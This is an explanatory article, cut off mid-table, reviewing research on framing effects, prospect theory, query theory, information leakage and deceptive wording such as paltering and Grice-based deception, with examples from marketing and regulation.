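# Framing, Cognitive Bias and Confusing Language in Deceptive Communication

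## What framing, cognitive bias and deceptive communication are

Framing is choosing one description over others that fit the same facts. A shop can label the same minced beef "75% lean" or "25% fat". *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, reports that people who see the "lean" label rate the meat as less greasy, better tasting and of higher quality. A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice caused by how something is described.

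Psychologists often classify framing effects as cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgement from a stated standard of good reasoning. Random errors tend to cancel out over many people, but a bias pushes most people's judgements the same way, so sellers can exploit it. Deceptive communication overlaps with framing and bias but is distinct from both. A deceiver wants the target to believe something false, usually to obtain a purchase, signature, payment or vote, and can use careful wording to achieve this.

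### The disease problem

The classic experiment on framing was a short questionnaire. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read the programmes' results as numbers of lives saved, while another group of 155 read the same story with the results given as numbers of deaths.

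| Programme | What the students read | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A (saved) | "200 people will be saved" | 72% |
| B (saved) | 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 that none will | 28% |
| C (die) | "400 people will die" | 22% |
| D (die) | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that all 600 will | 78% |

The two versions describe the same pair of programmes. If 600 people are at risk and exactly 200 survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. Saving all 600 is the same event as nobody dying, and it has a probability of one third in both versions, so B and D are also the same. The gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, the same number that the sure programme saves for certain.

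A student who dislikes risk can reasonably prefer A to B. Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that this preference alone is consistent with standard decision theory. Preferring A to B and also D to C is inconsistent, because it means choosing the sure programme under one description and rejecting it under another.

No student saw both versions, so the experiment didn't directly show anyone changing their choice. But if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version, because 72% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and at most 22% would have chosen it under both wordings. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people value gains and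 losses.

### Description invariance

Framing can violate description invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, say this rule is so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Their medical example compares two treatments for lung cancer. Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years, while nobody dies during radiation therapy. When people read the figures as survival rates (90 of 100 live through surgery), 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they read the same figures as death rates (10 of 100 die). Experienced physicians were no less affected than clinic patients.

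Breaking the rule can cost money. In the 1981 experiments, 150 people made two choices side by side:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people took the sure gain (84%) and the risky loss (87%). Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options most people rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the gamble is won or lost. Yet 73% of people picked the worse pair and only 3% picked the better one. When 86 people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better pair. Whoever describes a choice can therefore determine whether people see that one option is worse.

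The rule depends on the two descriptions being equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman's test is whether the person choosing would, on reflection, regard them as the same problem. Descriptions that differ only in arithmetic pass easily, but those that differ in ordinary wording often don't. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, notes that in the mid-1970s between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. These can be seen as the same policy, but if "forbid" suggests something harsher, people were answering two different questions and made no mistake.

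### Kinds of frame

Druckman distinguishes two meanings of "framing". Equivalency framing describes one fact in two logically equivalent ways, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment. Emphasis framing stresses some relevant considerations over others, so differently framed messages also differ in content. A newspaper can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a question of free speech or of public safety, and a politician can present spending on the poor as a chance for people to get ahead or as a cause of higher taxes.

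Description invariance applies only to equivalency framing. A voter who likes the spending and dislikes the taxes is responding to two different considerations, which is not inconsistent, though the voter may still have received one-sided information. This distinction is easy to miss because most of the literature is about emphasis framing. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% dealt with emphasis and only about 20% with equivalency.

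Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, divided equivalency framing further. One type, risky-choice framing, describes a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses. The disease problem is the textbook case, but the same choice can also arise when an investment loses money. Suppose a client has $6,000 in a failing fund, and holding on offers a one-in-three chance of getting it all back and otherwise leaves nothing. An adviser can say that selling now keeps $2,000 or that selling now loses $4,000. If people treat money as the students treated lives, the second wording makes holding on more tempting.

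Attribute framing describes one feature of something in positive or negative terms, as the beef labels do, with no gamble involved. The evidence is mixed on whether such a label still affects people who have tried the product. Flusberg and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which it still affected people's ratings after they had tasted the beef. Kühberger cites research from 2023 in which the label's effect shrank or vanished once people had tried the product.

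Goal framing stresses either the benefit of acting or the harm of not acting. *Framing Effect*, a teaching text by Brohmer and von Götz, gives the example of a campaign that could urge people to vote "to secure your future" or "to stop disaster". These two messages are only loosely equivalent, since a person could expect no disaster and still want a more secure future. Druckman describes an experiment in which some women read that breast self-examination raises the chance of finding a treatable tumour, and others read that failing to do it lowers that chance. These messages are closer to equivalent because both compare examining oneself with not doing so. The second group was more likely to examine themselves, but Kühberger, citing later evidence, doubts that goal framing has much effect in general.

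### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and lying

None of these frames has to include a false statement, so judging when one is dishonest takes some care. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" as the broadest term, covering any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the target's reasoning. Coercion forcibly restricts the target's options without interfering with their reasoning.

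Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposals by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. Nagging, for instance, is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because the target will almost certainly notice it.

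It is also hard to say when framing is manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients more often choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon who cites the survival rate for that reason may be manipulating them. Defenders reply that the surgeon has to put the number one way or the other, and that even a surgeon who gives both must give one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy. Passengers on a packed train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The analogy shows that framing isn't innocent merely because some frame is unavoidable, but whether the surgeon has done wrong depends on whether the patient reasons worse as a result. The surgeon hasn't necessarily deceived anyone either, since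 a patient who can work out the fatality rate from the survival rate still has the facts right.

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, whether by false statements or by true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. Under this definition, a statement can be a lie even if it deceives no one.

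People can also deceive without lying, as an example in the same entry shows. John is dating Mary and asks her whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that the two haven't met, he holds a false belief that Mary meant him to hold, even though everything she said was true.

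John's conclusion rests on an implicature, which is what a listener reasonably takes a speaker to mean beyond the literal words. He asked a yes-or-no question, and news of a long illness sounds like a no. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this tactic paltering, "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression", and distinguishes it from passively leaving out relevant information and from actively stating falsehoods. Some philosophers would call Mary a liar even though her answer was literally true, because she implied something she believed to be false. The beef label could also be paltering, if the shop meant "75% lean" to suggest that the meat was leaner than most and it wasn't.

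Many deceivers care less about belief than about compliance, which means that the target does what the message asks. People sometimes comply without believing the message, as when they pay to end an awkward phone call, and they sometimes believe a sales pitch but buy nothing. An experiment that measures only opinions therefore does not show whether participants would have paid.

### How to read the size of an effect

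The simplest measure is the gap in percentage points. In the disease problem, support for the sure programme fell from 72% to 22%, a gap of 50 points. For ratings, researchers more often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual scores. If one group rates the beef 5.0 out of 7 on average, another rates it 4.4, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.2, then d = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets readers compare studies that used different scales.

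A value of d is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a correlation, r, for which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With two groups of equal size the formula is r = d / √(d² + 4). Kühberger works the case of d = 0.60, roughly where later estimates put the disease problem:

r = 0.60 / √(0.36 + 4) = 0.60 / 2.09 ≈ 0.287

For an outcome that happens half the time overall, an effect of d = 0.60 is comparable to raising the success rate from 36% to 64%. These rates are 50% minus and plus half of r, rounded to the nearest whole number. If the wording only ever pushes people in one direction, about 28 in every 100 change their choice because of it. The same calculation in reverse converts the original 50-point gap into a d of about 1.15, nearly twice 0.60.

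Published averages can mislead, usually because of publication bias. Studies with positive results are published more often, which inflates the average effect. Journals have long favoured "statistically significant" results, by convention those that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Suppose 20 teams test a phrase that does nothing. On average, one of them gets a significant result by chance, and if only that team publishes, the phrase appears to work. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, has the same problem. Statisticians have several ways of correcting for it but disagree about their merits.

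A cleaner remedy is to count every result, regardless of outcome. The Many Labs project did this in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), which tested 13 known psychological effects, including the disease problem, on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated consistently, one got weak support and two failed to replicate.

That design also reveals heterogeneity, which is variation in an effect between studies or settings beyond what chance would produce. Many Labs found that it mostly made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, in the United States or elsewhere. Changing the task can matter far more. Across the versions of risky-choice framing that Kühberger reviews, d ranges from 0.16 to 0.91, so an average across them is a poor guide to the effect of a particular sales page or phone call.

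### Four views of how wording works

Researchers who accept most of these findings can still disagree about why wording influences people, and how much. The best-known view, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, is that wording exploits predictable errors of judgement, so that even a true and complete description can lead people to choose badly. Others, including Flusberg and colleagues, think people respond sensibly to the information a choice of words conveys. If so, deceivers succeed by inviting reasonable but false inferences. A third view is that odd or needlessly difficult language confuses people, which lowers their resistance to whatever request comes with it. Sceptics answer that wording has only a weak effect and that people are much harder to fool than these views imply.

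## First view: wording exploits predictable errors of judgement

Kahneman, Tversky and the scholars who apply their work to markets hold that people misjudge choices in predictable ways, so whoever describes the options can influence which one people choose. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) note that a frame can affect a decision without anyone noticing, but that people can also use frames "deliberately to manipulate the relative attractiveness of options".

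Kahneman and Tversky compare framing effects to optical illusions, which persist after the viewer knows about them. People contradicted themselves even when they answered both versions of the disease problem within a few minutes. After rereading the problems, they typically still wanted the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other, and they also wanted to be consistent. If framing works like this, warning people about it won't help much. But some frames are easier to see through, such as the paired bets once the researchers had added up the figures.

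### Prospect theory

In prospect theory, a person making a choice first forms a picture of the options (the framing phase) and then judges how attractive each one is (the valuation phase). Tversky and Kahneman (1992) quantified the valuation phase in *Advances in Prospect Theory*.

People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, the level they treat as neutral, and seldom think about their total wealth. When the disease problem describes outcomes as lives saved, the reference point is 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain. When it describes them as deaths, the reference point is no deaths, so every death is a loss.

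A value function then turns each gain or loss into a subjective value. Its main property is diminishing sensitivity, so a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. The difference between winning $100 and $200 feels larger than the difference between winning $1,100 and $1,200. This makes people cautious about gains, because saving 600 lives doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200. It also makes them gamble to avoid losses, because 600 deaths don't feel one and a half times as bad as 400.

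People also weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. In the 1992 experiment, the typical participant would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a win of about $202.

When people weigh possible outcomes, they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones compared with certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 95% to 100% seems a bigger improvement than raising it from 30% to 35%. Tversky and Kahneman call these distorted probabilities "decision weights".

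For a gain or loss of size x, the estimated value function is:

- gains: v = x^0.88
- losses: v = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, and the factor of 2.25 produces loss aversion. Both are medians from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money, so applying them to lives only illustrates how the theory works. With the probabilities left unweighted, the disease problem comes out like this:

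| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 92.8 | Sure programme |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −438.5 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −417.7 | Gamble |

The preference reverses, as it did among the students. The reversal comes from moving the reference point and from diminishing sensitivity. Loss aversion does not contribute to the reversal, since the factor of 2.25 multiplies both values in the bottom row and can't change their order.

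Decision weights add to the effect, mostly in the deaths version. Under the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, a one-third chance of saving everyone counts as about 0.34, so the gamble's value barely changes. A two-thirds chance that everyone dies counts as only about 0.56, which improves the gamble's value from −418 to about −353. The theory therefore predicts a stronger preference for the gamble in the deaths version than for the sure programme in the other version. The students' choices fit this prediction, with 78% choosing the gamble in the first case and 72% choosing the sure programme in the second, although a difference that small could be chance.

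The theory predicts the behaviour of groups better than that of individuals. When the same students priced the same gambles in different sessions, the correlation between their two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. This inconsistency matters less to someone who sends a message to a million people than to someone trying to persuade one person on the phone.

A bigger gap is that prospect theory has no formal account of the framing phase. It predicts what people will prefer once they have adopted a reference point, but it can't predict with certainty which one a given sentence will lead them to adopt, which is what a deceiver tries to control. It also has trouble explaining results from some versions of the disease problem. An outcome of zero has a value of zero, so deleting the words about a two-thirds chance that nobody is saved should make no difference. But Wall, Crookes and colleagues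 (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, point out that the framing effect shrinks when researchers delete them.

### Associations and the order of reasons

According to Kühberger, most researchers explain attribute frames like the beef label by association. "Lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones, and people judge the meat accordingly. Prospect theory's account of risk explains little about this effect.

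It isn't clear how much of this comes from emotion. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect*, a meta-analysis covering 5,772 people, found that messages about gains produced somewhat more positive emotion (d = 0.31) and messages about losses somewhat more negative emotion (d = 0.22). The messages were goal frames, so the results support the explanation of the beef label only indirectly. The label has a weaker effect on people who have tried the product, which Kühberger takes as a sign that attribute framing works more through thought than through emotion.

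Query theory, which dates from 2007, gives a more detailed account of the thinking. According to the theory, people decide by asking themselves for reasons to choose one option and then for reasons to choose the other. Recalling the first set of reasons makes it harder to recall the second, so people end up with more reasons for the option they considered first. A frame influences which option they consider first.

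This account covers choices with and without risk, and it allows the same label to affect people differently. Wall and colleagues cite an experiment in which calling a carbon charge a "tax" rather than an "offset" changed how Republicans reasoned about it but not how Democrats did.

Wall and colleagues tested query theory on a version of the disease problem in which 720 people are at risk. In their first experiment, 170 participants typed their thoughts one at a time before choosing a programme, and afterwards sorted the thoughts by which programme each one favoured. Participants who read about lives saved listed on average 1.18 more thoughts for the sure programme than for the gamble, compared with 0.41 more among those who read about deaths. This fits the theory, but people might have leaned towards a programme first and then thought of reasons for it.

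In the second experiment, the researchers dealt with that problem by telling 534 people which programme to list reasons for first. Some followed the order that the frame would encourage, starting with the sure programme if they had read about lives saved and with the gamble if they had read about deaths. The others followed the opposite order. In the encouraged order, the odds of choosing the sure programme were about 5.8 times as high with the "saved" wording as with the "die" wording. In the opposite order, they were only about twice as high. Using a standard conversion to Cohen's d, the framing effect fell from about 0.97 to 0.39.

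Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025) found much the same when they pooled results from 27 papers in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*. Manipulating the order of reasons reduced the effect of the frame on choice from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39. For a choice that splits evenly overall, this means the wording changes roughly 19 choices in every 100 instead of 42.

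In Wall and colleagues' experiments, the larger effect came from people who had to list their reasons in the order that favoured the frame, which may have strengthened it. When people in the first experiment listed their thoughts freely, 71% chose the sure programme with one wording and 55% with the other, a d of about 0.38, which is no larger than the effect that remained after the researchers reversed the order. The difference between the two orders therefore does not show that a little reflection removes more than half of a framing effect.

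Another pair of experiments, which used photographs and a story about children with Ebola, had more encouraging results. The d was about 0.69 when people listed their thoughts freely and 0.34 when they listed them in the opposite order. If the other studies in the meta-analysis also compared one imposed order with another, the fall from 0.92 to 0.39 probably overstates how much the exercise would help someone who would otherwise have been left alone.

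The experiments still give good evidence that the order of reasons is one cause of framing effects, though probably not the only one. Composto and colleagues found that the frame had only a modest effect on the order (d = 0.34), and that the order and content of the reasons together explained only part of the frame's effect on choice. Wall and colleagues had expected some of the effect to remain, because they thought people struggle to suppress the order that a frame suggests.

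### How a deceptive message could use these errors

The best-known commercial example concerns credit cards. Suppose a coat costs $100 in cash and $103 by card. The shop can call the difference a cash discount, which makes $103 the normal price, or a card surcharge, which makes $100 the normal price. Tversky and Kahneman report the economist Richard Thaler's observation that credit-card industry representatives wanted shops to call it a discount.

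Prospect theory explains why. A customer who pays by card forgoes a $3 gain if the price difference is called a discount, and suffers a $3 loss if it is called a surcharge. With the 1992 estimates, the gain is worth 3^0.88 ≈ 2.6 and the loss −5.9, so "surcharge" gives customers more than twice as strong a reason not to pay by card. The lobbying shows that the industry expected customers to care about the label, but not that they did.

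Neither label deceives anyone if both prices are on display. But the shop would deceive people if it advertised the coat as "normally $103, now $100" when almost everybody had always paid $100. Customers would then believe something false about the usual price and measure their saving from a reference point the shop had made up.

A made-up price can also act as an anchor, a starting figure from which people adjust too little. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, a law review article on how firms exploit bias, Hanson and Kysar (1999) suggest that a low first estimate of a product's danger may also act as an anchor, so that people don't raise it enough when they read a warning.

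Loss aversion is harder for sellers to use than it appears, because people don't usually experience ordinary spending as a loss. Kahneman and Tversky say that a shopper compares a new camera with the tent the same money could buy, and they expect loss aversion to matter little in routine purchases. A seller can still use it by threatening the customer with some other loss, or by presenting a payment that might feel like a loss as the price of something.

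There is good evidence that the second approach changes answers on questionnaires. Kahneman and Tversky cite a study in which 80% of people preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50. Yet only 35% refused to pay $50 for insurance against the same risk. They also asked 132 undergraduates about two bets that are really the same:

- a 10% chance to win $95 and a 90% chance to lose $5;
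- a $5 ticket for a lottery with a 10% chance to win $100.

People are more willing to accept a possible loss when it is described as the cost of a chance to win. "Choices, Values, and Frames" (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) describes an experiment that offered 132 students two bets. The first was a gamble with a 10% chance to win $95 and a 90% chance to lose $5. The second was a lottery that cost $5 to enter, with a 10% chance to win $100 and a 90% chance to win nothing. The two bets have the same net outcomes, but 55 students accepted one and rejected the other. Of these students, 42 rejected the gamble and accepted the lottery, while 13 did the opposite. This may be part of why advance-fee frauds ask for a "processing fee", since a fee sounds like the cost of getting something.

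False scarcity is an example of the first approach. If a website claims that only two rooms remain, a customer who was just browsing may start to think of the room as something to lose. When the claim is false, it is an ordinary lie, and prospect theory only suggests why it might be profitable. The theory doesn't predict how many customers will start to see the room as theirs, so we can't use it to estimate how much the lie is worth.

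Diminishing sensitivity lets sellers make extra charges look small. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said yes, but when it cost $125, only 29% did. By the same logic, a $5 charge attracts less attention on a large bill than on a small one. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people find it easier to buy a car stereo while they are buying the car.

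Decision weights make certainty attractive, and a message can create an impression of certainty without stating anything false. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it more attractive when told that it worked fully against one of two equally likely strains than when told that it worked in half of cases. Insurers can create a similar impression by stressing complete protection against a named danger such as fire, though every policy leaves the buyer exposed to others.

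Borrowed authority, the use of an expert's or institution's standing to support a claim, relies on a different error, confirmation bias. People tend to read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe. Hanson and Kysar suggest that a firm can first create a good impression of its product and then supply evidence that doesn't clearly contradict it. They think this may be why advertisements contain so many surveys of physicians and so many impressive bar graphs that convey nothing. They offer this as an example of what firms might do and don't test it.

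### Why competition would reward the exploitation of bias

Hanson and Kysar argue that market competition puts honest sellers who decline to use these methods at a disadvantage. Firms that lead customers to underestimate a product's risks or overestimate its benefits can sell more of it at a higher price, so their rivals have to do the same or lose business. This can happen without anyone studying psychology, because firms that stumble on an effective phrase will grow and others will copy them. The economists Akerlof and Shiller made a similar argument for a general audience in *Phishing for Phools* (2015).

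Hanson and Kysar think manufacturers will exploit whichever biases make their products seem safer, so researchers don't need to settle whether consumers generally overestimate or underestimate the dangers of products. Legal scholars had been debating that question, but Hanson and Kysar think the research can't answer it, because some biases raise people's estimates of risk, others lower them, and nobody can tell in advance which will be strongest. The same person might ignore a statistical warning and overreact to a vivid television report.

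They compare the market to a psychology survey. Knowing something about the respondents helps to predict whether a survey will find framing effects, but it helps more to know that the questions were written by a psychologist who wants to find them.

The comparison is a good one, but it also shows why the theory is hard to refute. Hanson and Kysar say that firms will exploit biases even if no researcher has discovered them, so almost any successful advertisement can count as evidence for the theory. They also say little about the possibility that a rival will make money by exposing the trick. A shop with no hidden charges has a reason to tell customers about its competitors' charges, and how often that works is a factual question.

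Hanson and Kysar's companion article, *Some Evidence of Market Manipulation* (1999), supplies some of the missing facts. It reviews marketing research and common practices at petrol stations and supermarkets, and then the cigarette industry. This is good evidence that firms try to influence perceptions, but it is less useful for judging how much a particular choice of words contributes to sales, since a cigarette company also relies on addiction, price and distribution.

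Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, calls the practice "nudging for profit" and concedes that its effects had so far been small: a shopper might pay slightly too much or buy something on impulse. Calo expected this to change because online firms keep detailed records of each customer and design everything the customer sees. They could therefore look for the mistakes a particular person makes, instead of relying on the average person's biases, and choose when to approach that person. One marketing study had already recommended selling beauty products on Monday mornings, when women reportedly feel least attractive.

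### What its supporters want regulators to do

If careful wording can mislead people without a false statement, a ban on false statements won't be enough. Calo found that American regulators had done little about this. Until 2011, the Federal Trade Commission had never brought a case over the unfairness of "negative option" marketing, in which customers keep paying unless they cancel. The website it sued that year was close to outright fraud.

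Supporters of this view disagree about the remedy. The legal scholars Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that regulators use people's biases to protect them, for example by requiring warnings that stress losses and vivid cases. Hanson and Kysar replied that a manufacturer can counteract even a well-written warning with advertising, promotions and prices.

Hanson and Kysar prefer enterprise liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the injuries its products cause whether or not it was careless. Their *A Response to Market Manipulation* (2000) develops the case for it. A firm could still make its product seem safer than it is, but it would have to pay for the resulting injuries, and its prices would reflect that cost. Calo proposes that companies set up review boards to vet their research on consumers and offer paid versions of their services with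 more privacy. Sunstein's 2025 book on manipulation goes further and defends a right not to be manipulated.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, objects that regulators probably have the same biases as consumers. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires officials to decide which wording is best. It is less serious for enterprise liability, because a court can establish that a product injured someone without working out which bias led that person to buy it. But enterprise liability only works against firms that stay in business long enough to pay, so it offers little to people who lose their savings to a fraudster on the phone.

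## Second view: wording misleads through reasonable inference

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie think a shopper who prefers "75% lean" beef to "25% fat" beef may be reasoning well, whereas the first view treats this preference as a mistake. Shops don't pick labels at random, so the choice of label is evidence about the meat. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the same case about patients in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018). A doctor who quotes the survival rate is often hinting that the operation is a good idea, and a patient who takes the hint hasn't made an arithmetic error. Flusberg and colleagues extend the argument to most framing effects.

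If this view is right, a deceiver can mislead people whose reasoning is sound. Listeners assume that speakers choose their words to be helpful, because speakers usually do, and the deceiver takes advantage of that assumption.

### Information leakage

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, call the process information leakage. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie argue that description invariance is a reasonable rule only for information-equivalent descriptions. A shopper can't be told that the beef is 75% lean without also learning that somebody chose to call it that rather than 25% fat.

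Their main example is the half-full glass. In 2003, McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked people to describe a four-ounce cup with water up to the two-ounce line. According to the Joyful Public Speaking blog post *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), 88% called the cup half full if it had started empty, but only 31% did if it had started full. People tend to mention whichever quantity has increased or is higher than they expected.

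A listener can work backwards from this. If the cup was equally likely to have started empty or full, Bayes' rule gives:

- probability that it started empty, given "half full": 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.31) ≈ 0.74
- probability that it started full, given "half empty": 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.12) ≈ 0.85

Someone who guessed the cup's history from the wording alone would be right about 79% of the time.

People do make this guess. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then place "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Participants more often chose the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup. Their answers to a questionnaire afterwards showed they hadn't realised the experiment was about wording.

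People show the same habit when describing dice rolls. Participants rolled a die six times, and in some cases black and white came up three times each. When only one side of the die was black, 83% described the result by the number of black rolls, since three is more than such a die would usually give. When five sides were black, only 36% did.

The clue isn't equally reliable everywhere. *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* (Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues, 2018) reports a study that put the glass question to 200 people in Japan. In that study, 40% chose "half full" for a glass that had been empty and 21% for one that had been full. A listener who guessed from those answers would be right about 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

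Speakers often don't know that they are giving the clue. Of the Japanese participants whose wording fitted the pattern, 47% gave the earlier water level as their reason. In a second experiment, participants saw the other water level only in a picture beforehand. It still affected their wording (52% against 33% chose "half full"), but none gave it as a reason. This probably helps deceivers, because listeners are used to honest speakers giving the clue by accident and have little cause to suspect that someone has planted it.

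Frames can also reveal what a speaker thinks of something. In a 1989 experiment, people playing the part of supervisors gave a larger budget to a research team with 30 successes in 50 projects than to one with 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie later described either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with the same success rate, and asked participants to report on it. Participants were much more likely to report the successes if the team was brilliant. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

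But in the 1989 experiment, the researchers chose the wording, so the supervisors could learn nothing about the team from it. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that the supervisors' response was still reasonable, because in ordinary life the wording would have been a good clue. A shop that labels unusually fatty mince "75% lean" exploits an inference that would serve customers well at an honest shop.

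Default options, which apply if a customer does nothing, can work similarly. In *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue that people who set defaults tend to choose them in ways that convey relevant information. A customer who leaves a box ticked may therefore be accepting what looks like advice.

A careful listener would also ask what the speaker wants. Nearly every butcher would rather write "lean" than "fat", so customers should learn very little from the word. People seem to make some allowance for this, since Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, found smaller framing effects when the speaker was a competitor. If so, a deceiver should do better posing as an adviser than appearing as a seller.

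Information leakage explains attribute frames much better than it explains the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie asked people which disease programme they preferred and then had them describe both programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. This result is promising, but in the original problem both programmes have the same frame. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown why a speaker who describes both in terms of lives saved would be recommending the sure one.

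The psychologist David Mandel suggests that readers may instead take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the sure programme really is better in the first version. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because similar effects occur with bets, and few people would take a sure gain of $240 to mean "$240 or more".

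### Comparisons that set a standard

Grammar can also lead people to an inference. If someone says a local wine is as good as champagne, listeners understand that champagne is the standard. In 2018, Eleanor Chestnut and Ellen Markman found that the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" works the same way. People who read it were more likely than people who read "boys are as good as girls at math" to think boys had more natural ability, although both sentences state that the two groups are equal.

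In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 597 people and tried to find out who was affected. Participants read a short report about equal test scores and then chose which group was "naturally more skilled". The researchers also asked them which part of the report had influenced them most.

| Participants | Chose boys after "girls do as well as boys" | Chose boys after "boys do as well as girls" |
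|---|---|---|
| Did not mention the comparison (29%) | 77% | 35% |
| Mentioned the comparison (71%) | 51% | 29% |

Participants also took a test of how well they could connect a writer's wording to the writer's beliefs. It concerned two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans, and a journalist who privately thought one of them more talented. Participants had to work out which sentence the journalist would write, or what a journalist who wrote a given sentence must believe. Those who had chosen the group that the report used as the standard got 80% of these questions right, compared with 70% for the others. People who were better at these inferences were therefore more likely to be misled, as the second view predicts, though the difference was modest (d = 0.35). Two tests of reflective thinking didn't predict who would be affected.

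Participants could not answer that the groups were equally skilled, though they could report no confidence in their choice. This restriction may have made the wording matter more than it would in conversation, where people can accept that girls and boys are equal.

Some people seem to notice the inference and reject it. Participants who mentioned the comparison were no worse at inferring unstated meaning, but they were less likely to choose boys when the wording favoured the stereotype. Mentioning the comparison made no significant difference when the children were from Wyoming and Montana, where people had no such stereotype. Overall, 65% thought the Montana children were more skilled when Montana was the standard, and 43% thought so when Wyoming was.

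### Grice's maxims and information manipulation theory

Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the standard account of how listeners work out what a speaker means. Listeners assume that the speaker is cooperating with them and therefore following four maxims: tell the truth (quality), give enough information but not too much (quantity), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). When the literal words seem to break a maxim, listeners look for a meaning that would be cooperative, which Grice calls an implicature.

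Speakers can break a maxim openly. In Grice's example, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader sees that the teacher must know more and concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, so the teacher has not deceived anyone. Grice added that a speaker who breaks a maxim quietly is liable to mislead.

Steven McCornack's 1992 information manipulation theory is based on cases in which a speaker covertly breaks a conversational maxim, and it classifies deceptive messages by which maxim is broken. Suppose a used car's door was scraped in a car park and its frame was later bent in a collision. A buyer asks whether the car has ever been in an accident.

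| Maxim broken | Seller's answer | What the buyer concludes |
|---|---|---|
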